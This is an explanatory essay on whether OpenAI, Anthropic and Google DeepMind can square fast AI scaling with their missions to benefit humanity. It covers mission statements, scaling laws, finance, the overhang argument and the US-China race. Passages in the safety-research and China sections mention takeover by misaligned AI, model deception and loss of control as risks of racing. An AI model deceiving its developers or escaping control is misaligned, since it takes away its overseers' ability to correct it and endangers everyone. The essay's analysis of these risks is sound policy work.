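# Can scaling AI at all costs be squared with a mission to benefit humanity?

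## What do AI companies promise, and what does scaling involve?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. All three say they work for the benefit of humanity. They also pursue scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Researchers call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in money spent on chips and data centres. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier company is one that trains such models.

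Scaling is expensive, and AI companies themselves warn that the systems it produces could do great harm as well as great good. Whether scaling fits the purpose they claim for it depends on what they have promised and what scaling requires.

### The mission statements

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes the shortest promise. On its *About* page, it gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI describes it on that page as AI that is generally smarter than humans, but in older documents it defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

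Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes itself on its home page as a public benefit corporation dedicated to securing AI's benefits and "mitigating its risks". A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's earlier purpose statement, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), was more modest, referring to "building systems that people can rely on" and producing research on AI's opportunities and risks. In the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, the benefit of humanity had become a capitalised "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic added that it "cannot assure" investors that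 it will achieve this purpose, a kind of disclaimer that is common in prospectuses.

Google DeepMind states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" on its page *Finding humour in AI*. Felstead recorded a similar 2025 version, about AI that benefits everyone and helps to solve humanity's biggest challenges.

None of these statements mentions speed or size, but they differ in a way that matters for scaling. Google DeepMind's mission is to build something, while OpenAI's is to bring about an outcome. OpenAI adds that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome. Under that wording, OpenAI could slow down, or even lose the lead, and still succeed.

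OpenAI has also reworded its mission several times. As a non-profit, it must describe its mission in a yearly tax return, and Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. The 2016 mission included helping "the world build safe AI technology" and sharing plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI dropped the passage on open sharing in 2018. In 2021 it changed the aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself, and in 2022 it added "safely", making the aim AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, it cut the statement to the single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

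Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit governance, argued in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that the deletion marks a significant shift, because it coincided with OpenAI's move towards a more conventional business. The deletion is weak evidence by itself, because the sentence that remained is almost identical to one OpenAI had used since 2018, which never contained "safely", and OpenAI still says elsewhere that it is building "safe and beneficial AGI". Stronger evidence is that the same tax return also dropped OpenAI's description of itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which it had kept for five years after first taking money from investors who expected one.

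A smaller edit appears in the founding announcement of December 2015. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), both from that week, quote OpenAI as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site (2015) ends the phrase with "as possible" and omits "safely".

### The OpenAI Charter

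OpenAI gave its fullest statement of what it thought its mission required in its Charter, published in 2018. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for the duty of someone who manages another's affairs. It promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to cooperate with other institutions. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

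That last commitment encourages competition, but the Charter also sets a limit on it. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

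Few companies have ever promised to help a competitor win, but the clause is narrow. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival took safety seriously and how close it was. The promise also applies only when another company is ahead, so two companies that were equally close could each conclude that it was not yet time to help the other. It doesn't cover what OpenAI should do if it is ahead and its own system looks unsafe.

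OpenAI repeated the idea for several years. OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors then received less or nothing. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way OpenAI's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

The promise to step aside for a safer competitor is absent from the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". The principles don't specify what would trigger such a period. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside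 for a safer competitor. That somewhat overstates the change, because the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI has stopped listing the promise among the principles that guide its work, but has not openly withdrawn it.

### How scaling works

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and best-understood stage of training, a computer feeds the model a huge quantity of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and after every batch the computer slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers can scale the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or both. Increasing either takes more compute.

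Researchers measure the prediction error with a number called the loss, where lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model built to test it:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss. A/N^0.34 is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^0.28 is the loss added by having too little data. Training compute is about 6ND operations, since each token requires about six operations per parameter.

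Suppose a company makes its model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data. This takes 10 × 10, or 100, times the compute. The size penalty falls to 10^−0.34, or about 46 per cent, of its old value, and the data penalty falls to 10^−0.28, or about 52 per cent, so roughly half of the reducible loss is gone. Halving what remains takes another factor of 100, or 10,000 times the original compute. At constant prices, if the first training run cost $10 million, the second would cost $1 billion and the third $100 billion.

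For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the published formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. The hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss to about 1.81. Loss is a bad guide to usefulness because it is an average over all kinds of text, and a small improvement in that average can include the difference between failing to solve a hard problem and solving it. The formula predicts loss well, but it doesn't measure how useful a given reduction would be to anyone.

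In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Their fit put the exponents at about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With those values, the hundredfold increase leaves around 44 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss, compared with 50 per cent under the original formula, so the returns are slightly better but still diminish steeply. Cheaper chips and better training methods reduce the cost of any given result, so spending need not rise a hundredfold at each step, but companies have tended to put the savings into even larger runs.

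AI companies now spend compute on more than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use this method to teach models to reason, which means writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that results from mid-2023 made him confident that such training would scale. A model that reasons for longer usually answers hard questions better, but the company pays for that reasoning with every question, whereas it pays for pretraining once.

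Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because progress on methods tends to go with access to compute. He expects the next step to be automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. He calls this "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". On this view, a company cannot avoid the cost of compute by finding better algorithms, since finding most of them also depends on having compute.

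### From donations to private capital

OpenAI did not have such costs in mind when it started as a non-profit in 2015. It argued then that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on doing good. Its backers, including Altman and Elon Musk, committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

By Pachocki's account, several research projects showed steady returns to scaling around 2017, and OpenAI went looking for far more compute than it had planned. In March 2019 OpenAI, which then employed around 100 people, announced that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years", much of it in cloud computing and supercomputers. Donors could not easily supply such sums, and investors would want a return, so OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the non-profit's board. First-round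 investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Brockman and Sutskever, two of the founders, wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure was there "in particular to raise more capital".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, but OpenAI thought it needed far more. Vanian (2019) reported Altman's prediction under the headline *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured again, as a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation.

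OpenAI first concluded that its mission required frontier systems, then that frontier systems required scale, and finally that scale required investors. Each conclusion made sense given the one before it. But as a result, an organisation that had valued not having to generate a financial return could no longer carry out its plan without promising one.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, against revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the commitments run over many years and revenue was growing very fast, but the company has plainly bet on continued growth. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one group of contracts, with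 Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Each month's payment will be about three times OpenAI's entire founding pledge. Altman concedes that such purchases can "look weird" for companies with relatively small revenue, and attributes OpenAI's to a belief in "a future of universal prosperity".

### Three readings of "at all costs"

Taken literally, scaling at all costs means putting scaling ahead of every other aim whenever they conflict. This is incompatible with a mission to benefit humanity, which requires taking harm to people into account. The two would never conflict if more scaling always left people better off, but the companies do not believe that it does. Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophic and existential harm among the risks of advanced AI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it wrote that the damage from human-level AI "built or used incorrectly"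 was as hard to imagine as the benefit.

By September 2026, no one at the top of OpenAI defended scaling AI literally at all costs. In an essay on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. He signed it as chief scientist, but it was a personal essay and did not commit the company to anything. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying later that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Critics doubt that conduct matches these words. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation two days after Pachocki's essay and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

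"At all costs" can also mean that scaling goes ahead while other people bear the costs. The journalist Karen Hao makes this charge in her book *Empire of AI*. A company can do this without noticing a conflict, because costs that fall on workers, on writers whose text went into the training data or on people who live near data centres may never appear in its accounts. The risk of a catastrophe, which falls on everyone, does not appear there either. A promise to benefit *all* of humanity includes these people. A company can keep that promise and still impose some costs on them, as every large industry does, but it needs to explain what they get in return or why they would agree.

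On the mildest reading, "at all costs" is an exaggeration, and scaling is very large but has limits. The companies describe their own work this way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) should become relative to people. Altman added that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

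Scaling within limits is compatible with the mission, provided that the limits sometimes hold companies back. If a company raises a limit whenever its next model approaches it, the limit constrains nothing. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* repeats The Washington Post's point that companies went on releasing more advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace. New releases do not prove bad faith, since a company can slow down without stopping, but they show why a general statement in favour of limits settles little. It matters more what spending and what harm to others a company will refuse to accept, even when refusing means losing money or the lead.

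Four tests make that specific enough to check against evidence:

1. Does fast scaling beat a slower path in expected benefit? The comparison has to be with slower development. Showing that AI is better than no AI would not justify the speed.
2. Do the people who bear the costs share in the gains, or have they consented?
3. Can the company stop when the evidence says it should? Good intentions are only part of this. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has to keep earning, and a pause that would have been cheap for the OpenAI of 2015 could threaten its survival now.
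4. Who decides? Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". Yet directors of a public benefit corporation have wide leeway to decide how to measure their own success, according to experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, so a company can pass the other three tests in its own judgement while the people it means to benefit have no say in the marking.

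## Why do the companies say their mission requires scaling?

Leaders of frontier AI companies give five main reasons why a mission to benefit humanity requires scaling. All five carry some weight, but several are reasons to build frontier AI at all, or to be among the companies that build it, not reasons to build it as fast as possible.

### Delay has victims

The companies argue that advanced AI can cure diseases, reduce poverty and speed up science, and that scaling is the fastest way to get it. If they are right, each year of delay means that some people stay ill or poor, or die, when AI could have helped them. On this view, a company that wants to benefit humanity should scale as fast as it can.

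Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei (2026) was as hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He also gave a personal reason for urgency: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

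Many researchers also expect AI to speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through production and procurement before anyone benefits.

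In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he expects AI to produce more and better drug candidates, including some for diseases that nobody can treat today. But a candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process, and he warns that AI will overload that process unless it is reformed.

A fixed eight-year wait doesn't weaken the case for speed, since a drug discovered a year earlier would still reach patients a year earlier. The case is weaker if AI already produces candidates faster than regulators and clinics can test them, because a stronger model would then mostly lengthen the queue, and faster testing would save more lives. Amodei proposes reforms to speed up testing, such as letting regulators accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal studies. These would bring forward the benefits of whatever models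 exist.

The argument also omits the people a catastrophe would harm. Delay has victims too, but it postpones cures, whereas a large enough catastrophe would prevent them. Amodei's own position shows that hopes for AI don't settle how fast to build it. In the same September essay in which he predicted cures for most major diseases, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Someone can share all his beliefs about cures and growth and conclude that the mission requires AI soon, but not as soon as possible.

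### Safety researchers need frontier models

People who want to slow AI down usually want more time for safety research. The companies answer that researchers can't do much with the time unless they have advanced models to work on. A method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one, so researchers need systems nearly as capable as the ones that worry them. Strong models can also do some of the research. If safety research depends on frontier models for both reasons, slowing their development also slows the research, and a slowdown gains little.

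Amodei uses this argument to explain why he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. He compares studying alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend) on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. OpenAI's plan at the time relied even more heavily on progress in capabilities. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems.

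In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models help safety research but deny that this is a reason to develop them faster. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

The companies' argument still fails if models automate research. The safety progress researchers make at each level of capability is their monthly rate of progress at that level multiplied by the number of months before the next level arrives. Their total progress before any dangerous level is the sum over all the levels below it. Doubling the speed of scaling halves the time at every level and therefore halves the total, even if the monthly rate rises steeply from level to level because the models do more of the work.

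Amodei could reject a pause in 2023 and call for slower progress in 2026 without contradicting himself if research becomes more productive as models improve. In that case, the most valuable time to slow down is when models are already worth studying and not yet too dangerous to build. In a made-up example, models spend 12 months at each of three levels of capability, and researchers make 1, 4 and then 16 units of progress a month. They complete 252 units before the fourth level arrives, or 126 if models advance twice as fast. Six extra months at the third level would add 96 units, more than the 60 completed during the 24 months at the first two levels. Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and writes that even an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

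The calculation holds everything else equal. A company might answer that fast scaling brings in money to pay for more safety researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to use both their staff and their AI systems to improve capabilities.

A race can also make the results of safety research less useful. In a model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a safety range, which is the capability level it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the level it has reached. Tests for dangerous behaviour help it tell whether the frontier is about to leave the safety range. If it is, the developer has to stop or slow down, and Carlsmith calls the ability to do so capability restraint. A company that can't stop because a rival would overtake it releases the next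 model even when its tests show that the model is dangerous.

Better alignment also doesn't deal with every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and only one, a takeover by misaligned AI, is mainly a technical alignment problem. The others are deliberate misuse of AI that works as intended, a war to stop a rival from getting AI first, a series of disruptions that together break society's ability to respond, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems because competition rewards it. Addressing these requires laws, treaties and public debate. AI may help a little with that work, but legislatures can't speed up as much as computers can.

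Safety researchers therefore have a good case for working on the strongest models that exist, but that doesn't mean a company helps them by rushing to replace those models with stronger ones.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also trains frontier models because a careful company can change how its competitors behave. AI companies compete for researchers, customers and reputation, so when a prominent company gains these by adopting a safety practice, its competitors have to respond. A company needs strong models to be prominent and scale to build them, so by this reasoning a company that cares about safety should scale.

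*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". Amodei uses the term to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He stresses that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his recruitment example, Anthropic becomes known for some practice, X, and a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have told them this.

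Some evidence suggests that safety practices do spread between companies. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that rivals copied Anthropic's scaling policy within months. The policy was an early safety framework, a company's own published rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access inside the company as its employees. OpenAI made the same promise, and an accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended similar steps.

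The practices that spread may be weaker than those the first company announced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised both companies for the promise but found that neither was giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies may also copy the wrong practices. Amodei himself warns that when a company fixes its safety requirements for future models in advance, the ones that matter little can take 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list.

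The recruiting story is also flawed, because candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about a given safety practice. Zvi worries that other companies may then get a false impression of what recruits want. He thinks the effects are usually good, and a company that adopts a safety measure for a mistaken reason has still adopted it. But Amodei has a stake in the answer, and his account can't show which practices rivals would have adopted anyway.

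The main objection is that a strong new competitor speeds everyone up. Amodei concedes this, writing that a leading company can pull others upwards more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has sometimes tried to limit the effect. Amodei said at the CFR event that the company could have released a model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but chose to wait. That decision may have delayed a race slightly, but it did not prevent one.

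Zvi describes the result as two races at once. By building ever stronger models, Anthropic pushes others towards both superintelligence and better safety practices. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good those practices are, and he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He adds that a company can run the race to the top from second place or a tie for first. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay close enough to the front that researchers and customers take it seriously. To justify being first, Anthropic would need to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, and Amodei estimates neither.

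Competition for talent also spreads some practices more easily than others. Rivals lose little by matching a company that publishes a risk report, but they have a strong reason not to match one that holds back a model for six months, because the delay is expensive and they can gain customers during it. A company that holds back too often may also lose the position that made others take notice. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a new example from November. If rivals don't slow down in response to such delays, the race to the top can improve how companies build AI without changing their pace.

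### Gradual release and the compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), one of Altman's two arguments for moving early was that OpenAI should release each stronger system and learn from what happens. He reasoned that people, companies and governments adapt better to a series of modest improvements than to one enormous leap.

The other argument concerns a compute overhang, which is a stock of computing power that nobody has yet used to train a frontier model. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep producing chips, unused chips accumulate. When someone resumes training, they can use the whole stock at once, and capabilities jump by several steps with no time to adapt in between. Altman concluded that it would be safer to reach AGI early and slowly than late and suddenly.

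An overhang can speed up AI development. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that one explains much of the progress of the past four years. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and developers could use such chips to train language models. Huge amounts of digital text were also available. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year.

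If supply kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause in training, developers would have about 25 times as much compute when training resumed. Under the Chinchilla law, using all of it in one training run would remove almost 40 per cent of a Chinchilla-sized model's remaining reducible loss. That would be a large step to take at once, which is a fair objection to a pause that covers only training.

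Avoiding an overhang is a poor reason to buy more chips. The overhang is the gap between the compute that exists and the compute that AI developers use, so developers can shrink it by using more compute or by building less. In 2022, they had little control over how many chips existed, because most buyers wanted them for games. Now AI companies place the orders, and Anthropic, for example, has made commitments of over $900 billion. If a company trains at full speed to avoid an overhang while ordering data centres for years ahead, each order makes the possible jump in capabilities larger. Any later pause would then be more dangerous, which would become another argument against pausing.

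Slower construction would avoid most of this problem. Some would remain because chip factories can switch between products fairly easily, so production could recover quickly after a slowdown, although data centres would still take time to build. Developers could also accumulate new training methods while compute isn't growing, then apply them all at once later. How many they would accumulate is uncertain. If Pachocki is right that finding new methods depends largely on having compute, they would find fewer with less of it.

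More recently, scaling without interruption, which was supposed to keep progress smooth, has helped to produce the conditions for a sudden jump. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. This acceleration did not follow a pause. Automated researchers run on the same chips as everything else, so a company with more compute can run more of them.

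Altman's argument for gradual release is stronger, but it concerns only how companies release models, and a company can release them slowly while training them quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. During those months, the company keeps advancing while the public can't begin adapting to the new models.

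Small steps also have to come slowly enough for people to adapt. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he judged that governments' early measures were at least a year behind the technology. If adaptation is the aim, a company should release models at a pace institutions can follow, and by his account the present pace is already too fast.

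### Someone worse would build it anyway

The last argument does not depend on AI being worth the risk. Its premise is that several companies can build very powerful AI, and at least one will. If a careful company stays out, a less careful one will take its place, and the world will run the same risks with fewer safeguards. The careful company should therefore build it, preferably first. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument, because it assumes that someone else would replace whoever declines to act.

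AI companies have long made this argument. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it committed in its Charter to being at the cutting edge. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and Amodei argues that a careful enough company can make AI as a whole less risky than it would be if that company did not exist.

Any AI company can use this argument, because each can describe its rivals as the worse developers. A company in second place can say that it must catch up because the leader is careless, and the leader can say that it must pull away for the same reason. By racing, each makes it more likely that the other will build the technology anyway. The argument works equally well with values other than safety. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek rejected calls for a slower pace because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep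 advanced AI open and affordable.

The assumption that others would fill the gap if one company slowed down is also weaker than it sounds. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model now takes, judges that three have had little success, and concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace. If that is right, either of these two slowing down would make a noticeable difference. A rival would probably still reach the same capabilities, but the delay would provide the extra time that some people want for safety.

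Even if a rival were certain to replace any company that held back, this would justify less than companies need it to. It would mean that a careful company should be present and influential, and perhaps that it should stay ahead of anyone much more reckless. Humanity would gain nothing if a company overtook a similarly careful rival that was a few months ahead. Nor does the argument give a company with a six-month lead any reason to extend it to twelve, unless the company has a use for the extra time, most obviously safety work.

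### The race with China

Governments are harder to replace with a friendlier competitor, so the argument becomes more serious when it moves from companies to countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for an American race from four assumptions:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the rest of the world.
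3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another power is already racing or probably will.

On these assumptions, the United States should develop AGI as quickly as it can, avoid rules that slow its own companies, and try to slow China down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for this view in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argued for a lead partly on safety grounds, because only a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work on alignment without falling behind.

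Amodei writes that a country three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could let an authoritarian government repress its people permanently. Anthropic has since taken the position, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that democracies must lead in AI. The paper says that they have a substantial advantage in compute, but that Chinese companies are not far behind in model quality.

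Anthropic describes a favourable scenario, in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies shape the rules, and a bad one, in which China has almost caught up. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) reports the company's warning that such a close race would erode safety standards, and that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations. Anthropic's remedy is to make the race less close by slowing China.

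#### How large is the lead?

In September 2026, Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese AI at 6 to 12 months. Other estimates fall near the lower end of that range. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives about six and a half months. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who put the gap at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months for released models and would add about two months because American companies hold back their best models.

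The gap has also been fairly stable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

If China continued at the same speed regardless, a seven-month lead would mean the United States could delay by seven months in total before China caught up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's acknowledgement that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. So even on this pessimistic assumption, the China argument permits some delay.

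China's AI progress would probably slow if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies make faster progress by following close behind American ones, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. They can also buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies did, and adopt methods that American research has already shown to work. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

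ChinaTalk uses estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to quantify how much compute contributes to America's lead over China. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which should by itself produce a lead of around 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so on the same estimates each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose roughly that much of their lead, which is significant but would still leave them ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from November 2025, had reached a similar conclusion using rougher estimates. It estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth one to two years and considered the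 effect of likely safety measures too small to decide the race.

These figures undermine the claim that every month counts equally, though they rest on limited evidence about how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, and both essays could be wrong about how fast China would obtain better chips. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, and longer delays before release to leave the real gap about the same.

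#### Would winning deliver what the racers want?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would bring dominance. If AI improves through many small steps, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to overpower a rival, and such a lead would be hard to build. A rival can also steal the model. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where the top level stops the best-resourced governments. A rival that expects to lose everything may even sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

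The best argument that the mission requires scaling is recursive self-improvement. If AI systems build better ones ever faster, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one. But people are also most likely to lose control of AI when they rush its development, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control among three dangers of a race between the superpowers. The other two are that the United States might lose and that fear of losing might start a war.

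Racing makes it harder for a country to hold back when it would most need to. A government that has told its companies to put speed first will struggle to stop them when a test shows that the next system is unsafe, because stopping would defeat the purpose of the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation over racing. Countries could agree on mandatory safety tests, inspect each other's compliance and punish violations with sanctions. Inspections are easier while frontier AI needs very large data centres. If necessary, countries could agree not to build AGI yet. The Cold War showed that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely such agreements are, so they show that cooperation would be better than racing but not that countries can achieve it.

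They are less sure about deterrence. Under a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states would threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build superintelligence, covertly at first and by military attack as a last resort. This might buy time, but it might also lead to nuclear escalation, especially if good digital defences left missiles as the only credible threat. It would also become harder to enforce as more efficient methods let developers do without huge data centres.

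#### Is China racing?

If one country could be certain that the other would race regardless, racing might make sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. Each country's actions affect the other's, and if the United States raced, China would have a reason to race too.

When they wrote in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the open exchange of models and talent. Later evidence is mixed. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. But in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten described China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying one or two years behind in models and winning by putting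 AI into factories, robots and weapons.

Chinese companies are not slowing down either. NDTV Profit reported that they released 16 models in one month after Amodei's appeal. The releases show strong commercial competition, which does not require a national project to build superintelligence. They also suggest that Chinese developers did not think the American call for caution was addressed to them in good faith.

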